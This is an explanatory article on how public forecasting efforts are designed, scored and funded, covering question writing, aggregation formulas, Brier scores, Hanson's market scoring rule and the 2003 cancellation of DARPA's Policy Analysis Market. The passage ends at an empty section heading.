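# How public-good forecasting institutions have been funded and why many faded

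## What is a public forecast, and how is one produced?

A public forecast gives the probability of a future event, such as a 20% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by December, and anyone may read and use it. Since the late 1980s, universities, US defence and intelligence agencies, charitable foundations and a few small companies have paid for probability forecasts, mostly on subjects where past statistics give limited guidance, such as elections, wars, epidemics and new technology. The forecasters are usually crowds of volunteers, some of whom receive small sums, and the organisers combine their guesses into one number. Some sponsors published the results, while others circulated them only inside a government.

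Forecasters insist on numbers because words are easily misread. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) retells a case from 1961, when the US joint chiefs of staff gave an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs a roughly 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report later explained that they had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it as something better. A number also lets other people check the forecaster afterwards, which is hard to do with "a fair chance" because almost any outcome is compatible with it.

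### Writing the question

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, includes a question on whether Chinese military or maritime security forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea between 1 July and 31 December 2021. Under the rules, "fire" meant discharging a weapon with lethal intent, so water cannons, rubber bullets and ramming did not count, and the answer would be based on popular media reports. Without those rules, two forecasters who expected the same events might have answered 5% and 60% because they interpreted the question differently.

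Metaculus, a forecasting website that accepts questions from its users, has a long list of such precautions. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to name an authoritative source, think through borderline cases and plan for what happens if the source stops publishing. They also use the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and give the question a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails the test. A question on whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050 passes, but it covers only a small part of the original worry. Questions precise enough to pass are often narrower than the ones a minister or a general would like to ask.

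Making questions precise also takes work. Volunteer moderators at Metaculus review each draft question, typically within a week or two, and the site rejects most questions that would later take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

### Collecting and combining probabilities

A prediction market produces probabilities by having participants trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a particular date. If the contract trades at $0.60, readers can take the market's estimate to be about 60%. Someone who thinks the true chance is 70% expects the contract to pay $0.70 on average, so they can expect to profit by buying at $0.60, and the purchase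 pushes the price up slightly. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% sells and pushes it down. The price is only an approximate guide because fees, small budgets and having to tie up money for months can all stop traders from fully correcting a price they believe is wrong.

The money need not be real, and several of the markets in this history ran on play money or points. But every trade needs someone on the other side, and a question that interests only a dozen people may attract hardly any offers. One remedy is a market maker, a person or program always ready to buy and sell, often at a loss that a sponsor covers. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe the version in use at the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research funder of the US intelligence agencies. Each contract there paid $100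 in play money, and a program set the price of "yes" by the formula

price = $100 × e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought, and b is a constant that controls how far each purchase moves the price. The project set b at 250. On a new question the price stood at $50, and a trader who bought 100 "yes" shares moved it to $59.87. With a larger b the same purchase would have moved it less.

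In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly instead of trading, and they can revise them whenever they like. A formula then combines the probabilities. The simplest formula is a plain average, so if one forecaster says 40% on the South China Sea question and another says 10%, the combined forecast is 25%.

The Good Judgment Project did three further things to its averages. It discarded older forecasts; for its ordinary teams in the last season it kept only the most recent 20% on each question. It gave more weight to people with good records, so that the most accurate forecaster counted for roughly 16 times as much as the middling one. And it pushed the resulting average away from 50%, which sounds like cheating but has a rationale. As Mellers and colleagues explain, the average of many forecasts may understate what the group knows as a whole. If ten people each have a different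 reason to think an event unlikely, the ten reasons together justify more confidence than any one of them. The formula for the push is

new probability = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the average and a is a number fitted to past questions. At 1.5, the value the project used for those teams, 25% becomes 16%, and 70% becomes 78%. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government account of the tournament, mentions an average of 70% going up to 90%, which would take an exponent of about 2.6.

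These adjustments can determine whether a poll or a market is more accurate. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and covered 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts, but polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market after the researchers applied all three adjustments.

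### Resolution and scoring

After the deadline, somebody has to rule on how the question turned out. This ruling is called the resolution, and at Metaculus only the site's administrators may make it. Resolving the South China Sea question meant checking news reports for shots fired, which is simple if the reports agree. But clear rules can still produce a silly answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it. The question therefore resolved "no", and people who had correctly predicted the launch lost their bets.

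Organisers then score the forecasts, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question averages exactly 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average over many questions would have done better by always answering 50%.

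Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone thinks an event has an 80% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates to 100% or hedges down to 60%, it worsens to 0.20. Simpler rules don't reward honesty in this way. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that if a rule scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, a person predicting whether a fair die will land on six can expect a better score from saying 5% than from saying the true 17%.

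The same arithmetic shows how pushing an average away from 50% can help or hurt. If no Chinese ship opened fire, the plain 25% average would score 0.06 and the adjusted 16% would score 0.03. If one did, the scores would be 0.56 and 0.70. The adjustment helps a little most of the time and occasionally hurts more, and here it improves the average score only if such events happen less than about 21% of the time.

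Scores from different projects are not always comparable. Brier (1950) proposed the measure for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, "no rain" as well as "rain", which exactly doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. The scale runs from 0 to 2, the 80% forecast above scores 0.08 instead of 0.04, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.50. The IARPA tournament used this version. It also scored the forecast standing on each day and averaged over the days a question was open, which rewarded forecasters for being right early. Metaculus uses a different rule, based on logarithms, and its scores cannot be compared with those from either version of the Brier score.

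It is hard to judge a forecaster by the score on one question, since a sensible 80% forecast will look bad one time in five. With many questions, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In a small worked example by Stephan Kolassa, a forecaster gives twelve events a 75% chance and nine of them happen, which is a perfect match. Of twenty events given a 50% chance, nine happen, which is close. The match is worse at 0%, where two of the eight events the forecaster rated impossible happen.

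A good forecast needs more than good calibration. Brier listed ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That strategy scores 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecaster, who gave high probabilities on some occasions and low ones on others, scored 0.19.

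### Who benefits and who pays

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without using it up and if it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Similarly, a shipping insurer, a newspaper and a foreign ministry can all read the same published forecast of 16% for the South China Sea without using it up. An operator could try to charge for access, but as Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) points out, subscribers can easily share the price with others. Each beneficiary does best by free riding, which means letting someone else pay. As a result, nobody may pay for a forecast even when it is worth far more to its readers in total than it costs.

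People have more reason to pay for a forecast if they can keep it private. *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers* (2007), by Paul Tetlock (a finance scholar, not the psychologist) and Robert Hahn, models a farmer whose best planting decision depends on rainfall. She sets up a market in rainfall contracts and deliberately loses money to local weather experts, until losing another dollar would improve her planting by only a dollar's worth. If she hides the market price from everyone else, she keeps the whole benefit of knowing it, though in the model she still spends less than would be best for society. If her neighbours could also see the price, each would have a reason to wait for her to pay.

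Free riding may not be the whole explanation, though. Works in Progress notes that companies and governments could subsidise markets for their own use but almost never do. They hire analysts and consultants, who give reasons along with their estimates, and in most cases an organisation would act the same way on a 60% chance as on a 63% one. On this view, people decline to pay partly because the forecasts, in the form on offer, are not very useful to them. This is hard to distinguish from free riding from the outside, since both leave forecasts unfunded, but the remedies differ. A subsidy can make up for free riding, but it doesn't help if no one wants to use the forecast.

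Forecasts that circulate only inside a government are not strictly public goods, because officials can and do exclude outsiders. They still belong in this history because IARPA funded both internal and public forecasting, which used much the same methods, and because agencies face a version of the free-rider problem. Once one office has paid for a forecast on a shared network, every other office with access can read it for free, so none has much reason to pay.

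The clearest case of an accurate forecasting effort that closed is the prediction market that US intelligence officials launched on their classified network in 2010. Samotin and colleagues report that its forecasts were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Its funding expired in 2020 and it no longer operates. Several other efforts also forecast well and closed, so accuracy alone cannot explain which efforts survived. The competing explanations for the closures are political attack, grants with a fixed end date, too few people using the forecasts, and dependence on a single funder.

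## What does public forecasting cost, and who can pay for it?

The price of a forecast ranges from a few cents to tens of thousands of dollars, depending on who makes it and what else the buyer gets. In early 2025, as the US government cut foreign aid, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2025) wanted to know how far health spending would fall. It and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid Good Judgment Inc. $144,000 for forecasts on six questions, or $24,000 each. The company grew out of the Good Judgment Project, and 25 of its superforecasters (people picked for a record of unusually accurate forecasts) made the forecasts. By contrast, *Deploying a Forecasting Bot* describes how a superforecaster ran a template AI forecasting program for about 11 cents a question.

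### What the money buys

An organiser first needs software, but no longer has to build it. In August 2024, the UK's Cabinet Office (2024) looked for a company to supply an off-the-shelf crowd forecasting platform and run it as a service.

Writing questions takes continuous work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 questions and kept only 1,499 after checks for ambiguity, triviality and duplication. Human editors also let some bad questions through. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, so forecasters' work on them produced no score. Bosse and colleagues estimate a rate of about 4% for their automated system.

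Resolving questions takes fairly little time. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert to resolve 100 questions carefully, with AI help, which took an average of 13 minutes per question and up to 55 for the hardest. At the average rate, one person could resolve 1,000 questions in five or six weeks. It is harder to ensure that someone is still there when the deadline comes. Metaculus's *Labor Automation Tournament* includes questions about employment in 2035, and few grants last that long.

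Paying forecasters is another cost. The Labor Automation Tournament offers $35,000 in prizes for 93 questions, or about $380 a question. SciCast, a science and technology prediction market that George Mason University ran with IARPA money, had more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions. Most of its users played for points. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that small payments for activity caused dramatic spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The team then tried paying for accuracy over four months, with $2,250 in Amazon credit for each of the top 15 participants and $225 for each of the next 135, or about $64,000 in total.

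These prize figures leave out staff salaries, so they are not directly comparable with Good Judgment's $24,000 a question. Good Judgment also explains its forecasts to clients. Its *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025) contains median forecasts, the forecasters' reasons for expecting higher or lower spending, the resolution rules and a description of the method. Other contracts were of similar size. Open Philanthropy's *Good Judgment Inc* lists $75,500 for forecasts about COVID-19, $150,000 for bird flu and $231,000 for a review of the risk that advanced AI systems will seek power. Another forecasting company, Hypermind, received $311,333 for COVID-19 forecasts in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Hypermind — COVID-19 Forecasting*.

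These prices don't itemize the work of getting a forecast to someone who will act on it. That work includes finding out what decision is pending, writing a question that bears on it, and explaining the answer before the decision is made. Providers of conventional analysis do some of this work for their buyers. The Crown Commercial Service (2024), which buys for UK departments, paid £108,000 for the Cabinet Office's one-year subscription to geopolitical analysis from the firm Oxford Analytica. Forecasting services have to compete with such products for much the same money.

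### The subsidy a thin market needs

Prediction markets also need traders who lose money. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”* (2024) points out that well-informed traders can only profit at the expense of less informed ones. In sports betting, the losers are mostly people betting for fun. In stock markets, savers accept slightly worse prices because they want a long-term investment. Works in Progress argues that markets on most other topics attract neither group, because savers can earn a return elsewhere and gamblers like quick results. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £227,421 on a minor match already under way in Naples, but only £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer. When everyone in a market is well informed, each trader also has to wonder why another is offering such a good price.

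*Response to "Why prediction markets aren’t popular"* (2024) points out that contracts on the weather and on stock market volatility share these defects, yet have successful markets. But those contracts let firms insure against losses they already face, such as a gas supplier's losses in a warm winter. Few firms have a comparable need to insure against, say, a missile test, so I think the objection applies to only a minority of the questions that public forecasters care about.

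A sponsor can take the losing side instead. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised a way to do this with a known maximum bill, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, explains that it works as an automated market maker when many people trade and as an ordinary scoring rule when hardly anyone does, so even a lone participant can earn something by improving the price. The Good Judgment Project's pricing formula is the two-outcome version. The general rule starts from a cost function:

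C(q) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

Here n is the number of possible outcomes, qᵢ is the number of shares that traders hold in outcome i, and b is the constant that the sponsor chooses in the project's formula. Each share pays $1 if its outcome happens. A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q).

The sponsor can lose at most b ln n, the bound that *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives for a market that opens with no shares sold. Before anyone trades, every q is zero, so every term in the bracket is 1 and C equals b ln n. If outcome i then happens, the sponsor owes qᵢ dollars and has collected C(q) − b ln n. C(q) is never less than qᵢ, because the bracket contains e^(qᵢ/b) plus other positive terms, so the payout exceeds the money collected by at most b ln n.

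With b = $1,000 and two outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most $1,000 × 0.693 = $693. A hundred such markets would cost at most about $69,300. The $50,000 trading subsidy in the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, would have covered the maximum loss on 72 of them.

Suppose one of these markets opens at 50% and a trader believes the true chance is 80%. She can buy 1,386 "yes" shares for $916, which moves the price to 80 cents. She gains $470 if the event happens and loses the $916 if it doesn't. If she is right about the 80%, her expected profit is 0.8 × $470 − 0.2 × $916 = $193, and the sponsor's expected loss is the same. *LOPMM* (2026) states more generally that the sponsor's loss, averaged over outcomes at the closing prices, is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the closing probabilities are from the opening ones,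 so the sponsor expects to lose more when traders move the price further.

Traders therefore earn little for small corrections. Moving the same market from 50% to 60% earns a trader who is right only about $20 on average, which won't buy much research. To make that correction worth $1,000, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $50,000 and accept a possible loss of about $34,000 on a single question. A better formula can help only to a limited extent. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) shows that, in a broad class of market makers with the same maximum loss, none can absorb larger trades than all the others at every price level. A design that absorbs larger trades near 50% absorbs smaller ones near the extremes, or the reverse.

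The sponsor's maximum loss also depends on the opening price, since the b ln n limit assumes that all outcomes start at equal prices. If the sponsor opens the $1,000 market at 8%, it can lose up to $2,526 if the event happens and up to $83 if it doesn't. If 8% was a fair starting estimate, the expected loss is at most $279, well below the $693 limit for an even start. A sponsor running many markets can therefore save money by opening each one at a sensible estimate.

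Hanson's rule also lets people bet on combinations, such as whether one technology will succeed if another fails. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 joint outcomes, so the sponsor can lose at most $1,000 × ln 1,024, or $6,931, the same as for ten separate markets. The computing is much harder, though, and much of the SciCast team's work went into making it manageable.

### What a forecast is worth

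Whether these prices are reasonable depends on what the buyer would do differently with a forecast. Suppose a port can spend 10 on protection against a flood that would otherwise cost it 100, and the chance of a flood is 8%. Without a forecast, the port does nothing, because its expected loss of 8 is less than the 10 it would spend on protection.

Now suppose a reliable forecaster says 20% one third of the time and 2% the rest, for an average of 8%. When the forecast is 20%, the port buys protection for 10 and avoids an expected loss of 20. When it is 2%, the port buys none and faces an expected loss of 2. Its average cost falls to (⅓ × 10) + (⅔ × 2) = 4.67, a gain of 3.33. If the port's managers ignore the forecast, their expected cost stays at 8.

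The gain can also be zero when managers read every forecast carefully. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 9% three quarters of the time and 5% otherwise would get a better Brier score than one who always says 8%. But the port buys protection only when the forecast is above 10%, so the better forecasts would never change its decision.

At $24,000 a question, a buyer with the port's odds needs at least $720,000 at risk to break even on one decision. If its managers have only a one in ten chance of acting on the forecast, the buyer needs $7.2 million at risk. Ten ports facing the same flood could split the cost and break even with $72,000 at risk each, provided each paid its share.

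GiveWell's purchase shows how hard the gain is to measure. The superforecasters expected US health aid in fiscal year 2026 to be 52% of its 2024 level, with a rough 80% range of 18% to 73%. GiveWell had also surveyed nine outside experts, whose average was 52% too. GiveWell wrote that it put no substantial weight on any specific number, and concluded mainly that large cuts were plausible. So the superforecasters' central estimate probably had little effect. But GiveWell couldn't have known beforehand that the two groups would agree. It also planned another round of forecasts within a couple of months, which suggests its staff found the exercise useful.

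### Who pays, and until when

The people and organizations that pay for public forecasting usually want something other than the forecasts themselves, and what they want determines which parts of the work are underfunded and when the funding ends. Some of the entries below, especially those on venture investment, are inferences from the payer's incentives.

| Source of money | What the payer wants | What gets too little | What usually ends it |
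|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | A tested new method | Upkeep and service to users | The programme's end date |
| Agency operating budget | Help with the agency's own decisions | Public access | A budget cut, or the departure of a supportive official |
| Foundation grant | Public benefit in the foundation's chosen fields | Topics outside those fields | A change of strategy |
| Sponsored tournament or service contract | Answers to a set list of questions | Later updates, and questions nobody ordered | Final report or prize payment |
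| Trading fees | Profit or entertainment for traders | Slow or obscure questions | Action by a regulator, or too little trading |
| Venture investment | Fast growth and a profitable exit | Useful forecasts that attract few trades | Disappointing growth |
| University host | Research and teaching | Marketing and user support | The end of a grant, or the departure of the academic in charge |
| Unpaid volunteers | Enjoyment, reputation, a sense of being useful | Dull questions and routine maintenance | The organisers' loss of interest |

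Research contracts have funded some of the largest forecasting projects. Dawson (2017) reported in *USC ISI Leads IARPA Contract for developing Hybrid Forecasting Systems* that IARPA had awarded a University of Southern California team a four-year, multi-million-dollar grant for a system combining human and machine forecasts. SciCast belonged to a shorter programme, for which IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* gives a schedule of June 2013 to June 2015 and a target of about 1,000 events a year. The SciCast team had previously run DAGGRE, a market on world events, also with IARPA money. In *Announcing: SciCast*, Hanson declared DAGGRE dead and said the team had rewritten the software from scratch to handle ten times as many users and questions. Replacing one market with another makes sense for a research funder paying for better methods, but it is a strange way to run a service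 that people rely on.

SciCast then lost its main IARPA funding and went on hiatus. Its organisers expected to reopen in the autumn of 2015 with a major sponsor, but this had not happened by January 2016, according to Wikipedia's *SciCast*. Twardy (2018), one of the project's researchers, said in a talk that what remained was a small demonstration site on the university's servers. A university can keep a website running cheaply, but it takes more money to produce new questions and recruit forecasters.

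Funding from an agency's operating budget has no built-in end date, and the agency can commission forecasts on questions that matter to its staff. The Cabinet Office, for example, wanted forecasts on high-priority questions for its analysis and assessment work. But such an agency has little reason to publish the forecasts, and Works in Progress suggests that geopolitical forecasts may sometimes be more useful to a government if they stay private.

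Foundations come closest to paying for forecasts deliberately as a public good. Open Philanthropy hoped that its COVID-19 contract would help health security professionals and the wider public plan better, and Good Judgment updated the published forecasts daily. Metaculus has also received foundation grants. But what gets forecast then depends on one foundation's priorities. Open Philanthropy's *Good Judgment Inc. — H5N1 Forecasts* records that the foundation paid for COVID-19 forecasts in March 2020 and bird flu forecasts in February 2023. Both diseases were already spreading by then, so the contracts did not help readers who might have wanted an earlier warning.

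Tournament sponsors also choose the subject. *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Q3* announced four quarterly contests, each with $30,000 in prizes, to compare AI systems with the best human forecasters. OpenAI and Anthropic donated credits for participants to run their models. The questions in such a contest have to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, but they need not help anyone make a decision.

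An operator that supports itself with fees doesn't depend on sponsors, but it is exposed to regulators. Intrade, a real-money market that political enthusiasts followed for its election odds, suspended trading in 2013 because of regulatory issues, according to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015). Investors can fund a company through years of low fee income, as they have with the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, but they will push it towards whatever people trade most. Hanania, in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige*, doubts that financial rewards alone will make markets a major source of knowledge, even now that CNN cites their prices in election coverage. He thinks successful forecasters also need to gain prestige.

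Volunteer forecasters get mostly prestige and enjoyment in return, and they are selective about which questions they answer. When GiveWell posted questions on Metaculus, those about whether a particular aid programme would survive typically drew 19 to 36 forecasters. Questions about how much money would be spent, which GiveWell needed for budget planning, typically drew three to eight. But volunteers can keep a simple site running for a long time. Twardy's list of live markets in 2018 included the Foresight Exchange, which he described as very plain and possibly the longest-running prediction market.

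## Why was DARPA's Policy Analysis Market cancelled?

The Policy Analysis Market, a prediction market on the Middle East, is the best-known example of a forecasting project that ended after a political attack. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began funding its development in 2001 and cancelled it before it opened, on 29 July 2003, a day after two senators accused the agency of taking bets on terrorism. The accusation was the immediate cause, but the Senate had already voted to cut off the project's funding for a different reason, and no government agency had committed to using the forecasts.

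### The money and the design

Hanson, who was on one of the funded teams, recounts the project's origins in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran quantum computing research at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to fund work on prediction markets. In May 2001 DARPA asked for proposals to show that markets, which had done well at predicting elections and film revenues, could also answer defence questions. Two small firms won awards that December. Neoteric Technologies worked with professors at the University of Iowa, home of a long-running election market. Net Exchange, founded by the Caltech economist John Ledyard, brought in Hanson and his colleague David Porter, and its president, Charles Polk, named its project the Policy Analysis Market. DARPA later called the whole programme FutureMAP, short for Futures Markets Applied to Prediction.

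Each firm received $100,000 for a six-month first phase. DARPA had planned to give only one a second-phase contract, worth $750,000 over two years, but more money became available and both firms got one. Net Exchange also won $100,000 to keep working between the phases, and in the summer of 2003 six more teams received $100,000 each. At those amounts, the awards total $2.4 million, and the teams had probably spent at most about half of it when the programme ended. Foster had asked for another $8 million but did not get it. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) lists the request as $3 million for fiscal year 2004 and $5 million for 2005.

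The Net Exchange team first wanted to forecast instability all over the world. Before any trading began, it narrowed the plan to eight countries (Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey) because the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, charged a high price for judging afterwards how much instability each country had seen. For each country and quarter, traders would predict military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. They would also predict a few wider figures, including US GDP, world trade, US military casualties and the number of Westerners harmed by terrorism. This came to about a hundred basic markets.

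The team cared most about combinations of these, such as how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, then in neighbouring countries, and then the price of oil. Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, reproduces an example from the project's website. It combines the overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy with the survival of the Iraqi regime through the first month of a war. Each contract pays $1 if its combination occurs, at these prices:

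| | Iraqi regime survives the month | Iraqi regime falls | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordanian monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordanian monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Either | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The Jordanian monarchy has a 35% chance of falling overall. That chance is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60% if the Iraqi regime survives and 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 10% if it falls. A trader could also bet directly on the monarchy falling if the Iraqi regime survives. She would buy one share in "monarchy falls and regime survives" for $0.30, and 0.6 of a share in "regime falls" for another $0.30. If the Iraqi regime fell, she would get her $0.60 back. If it survived, she would receive $1 if the monarchy fell and nothing if it did not.

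Prices like these show that traders think two events go together, but a policymaker wants to know whether one would cause the other. Traders might expect Saudi Arabia to be calmer after US troops left because the United States would withdraw only once the country was already calm.

Combinations also made trading difficult. In Net Exchange's first design, buyers and sellers swapped packages of contracts, so anyone who wanted to bet on an unusual combination had to find people willing to take the other side. At the end of the first phase, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls "a serious failure".

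The team then ran laboratory experiments that compared two new mechanisms for trading combinations with a traditional one. Groups of six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, the number needed to give every combination of answers to eight yes-or-no questions its own probability. That left about seven seconds of one trader's time per price. An automated market maker gave the most accurate prices, and most of the second-phase money went into building a version that could handle the full set of markets.

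The team had budgeted only $50,000 for the market maker's losses, so it limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. By July 2003 it planned to open registration on 1 August and start on 1 September with 100 testers, each given $100 to trade with. The public would be able to join on 1 January 2004. Looney and the senators describe a more ambitious schedule, with trading from 1 October and a target of 10,000 traders. Hanson attributes the cautious version to doubts about funding, so the larger figures may come from an earlier plan that was still on the website.

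The team had considered running the market inside the government instead. Hanson says they opened it to the public because agencies faced legal problems in paying each other based on how events turned out, and because no single agency was strongly interested in taking part.

### 28 and 29 July 2003

On the morning of Monday 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, both Democrats, held a press conference about the market. Dorgan then gave a speech on the Senate floor, printed in the Congressional Record as *DARPA and the Futures Market* (Dorgan, 2003). He said people would be able to bet on whether someone would assassinate the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, whether the King of Jordan would be overthrown, whether terrorists would attack Israel with biological weapons and whether North Korea would launch missiles. He called it "unbelievably stupid" to think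 that a betting system could replace real intelligence. He said that if DARPA did not stop the project, the senators would try to end it through the budget. This was a serious threat because Dorgan sat on the subcommittee that wrote the defence budget.

His examples came from the project's material. According to Hanson, Polk had put the Arafat assassination and the North Korean missile attack in the faint background of a sample screen on the website, as colourful examples of miscellaneous contracts that might be added. The overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy was the worked example in the table above. The biological attack on Israel matches an example in DARPA's report to Congress that May.

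Hanson says the senators' charge was false because nobody planned to offer bets on individual attacks, and Looney agrees that such contracts were unlikely. But DARPA's own descriptions gave the senators good reason to think otherwise. Its May report explained FutureMAP with a contract that "pays $1 if an attack takes place". Even the press release announcing the cancellation described the research as a way to predict, and so prevent, terrorist attacks. *A good idea killed by bad PR* quotes a defence of the project, according to which few people would have objected if DARPA had presented it as a market in political and economic indicators.

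Newspapers repeated the senators' account the next morning. *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004) quotes the words "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque" from that day's coverage. Hanson's *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market* lists a Dow Jones report from 11:26 a.m. Washington time on 29 July that a Senate committee chairman had said the Pentagon would abandon the market. Within an hour, Reuters reported the same news from Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary. Hanson writes that in the day between the accusation and the cancellation, nobody in Congress asked whether the charge was true or whether the team could drop the offensive parts. DARPA did not defend the project.

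In DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), the agency's director, Tony Tether, gave both technical and political reasons. He asked whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks, and whether adversaries could manipulate the market. These questions were fair but not new. Net Exchange had been running experiments on manipulation from the start, and DARPA had awarded six more FutureMAP contracts that same summer. Tether also said he had reconsidered the problems in light of "the recent concerns", which are the only thing known to have changed.

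After the cancellation, Senator Ron Wyden argued that the market was a waste of public money. In his office's *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), he contrasted the $8 million request with the needs of schools and fire departments in Oregon. He also said the cancellation should be a step towards closing Terrorism Information Awareness, a much larger programme.

### Poindexter and the surveillance programme

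Terrorism Information Awareness, originally called Total Information Awareness, was a DARPA project to search large databases for patterns that might reveal terrorist plots. Critics feared it would let the government look through the private records of millions of Americans. The project belonged to DARPA's Information Awareness Office, headed by John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. According to InternetNews' *Terrorist Futures Site Sinks Poindexter*, a court convicted Poindexter in 1990 of deceiving Congress over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret scheme to sell arms to Iran and fund Nicaraguan rebels. An appeals court later overturned the convictions.

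Tether had recruited Poindexter after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a 2007 interview for DARPA, Tether recalled thinking the appointment was sensitive, more because of Poindexter himself than because of the programme. He also said he had nearly lost his own job over the surveillance project.

The market had little to do with any of this. Foster's research began before Poindexter arrived, and Hanson never met him. But in 2002 DARPA placed FutureMAP in Poindexter's office, where its work needed his approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* puts the fiscal year 2004 request for the office's programmes at $169.2 million, and the $3 million for FutureMAP was less than 2% of that.

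The surveillance dispute also helped bring the market to public attention. Under the Wyden amendment, Congress had ordered DARPA to explain the office's programmes by 20 May 2003 or lose their funding. The resulting report contained the description of FutureMAP with the Israeli example.

Wyden and his allies were close to shutting the office down before they turned to the market. On 8 July, the House passed its defence budget with a clause that restricted the use of the surveillance system but let research continue (Congressional Record, *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, 2003). Nextgov's *Senate seeks TIA halt* (2003) reports that the Senate went further on 17 July, 11 days before the press conference, and passed a ban on any further research spending. Hanson and Wyden's office both say the Senate's version also removed the money for the other programmes, including FutureMAP.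 The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and the outcome was uncertain. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the White House opposed the ban, and an official from Poindexter's office said in Nextgov's *DARPA seeks funding* (2003) that the Pentagon was lobbying Congress to save the programme.

This suggests another reason the market was cancelled so quickly, though no one at DARPA is on record as giving it. The Pentagon was trying to save an office with planned spending of about $340 million over two years. Defending an $8 million market would have made that harder, and dropping it might have helped.

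Cancelling the market did not save the office or Poindexter. Sources disagree on when he left, partly because some treat the first news of his departure as his resignation. Hanson writes that he resigned the day after the cancellation, but according to The Washington Times (2003), an unnamed defence official told reporters that day that Poindexter had decided to go and would offer his resignation within a few weeks. OODA Loop (2003) and CBS News both report that he dated his resignation letter Tuesday 12 August and said in it that he would leave on 29 August. Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* notes that, in the meantime, the commercial betting site TradeSports had opened a market on whether he would still have his job at the end of the month.

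Wyden and Dorgan said that Poindexter's departure was not enough. In *Senators Want Poindexter's Shop Closed* (2003), Dorgan blames "preposterous ideas" rather than Poindexter. On 24 September, House and Senate negotiators published an agreement that ordered DARPA to close the office immediately.

### The objections and the replies

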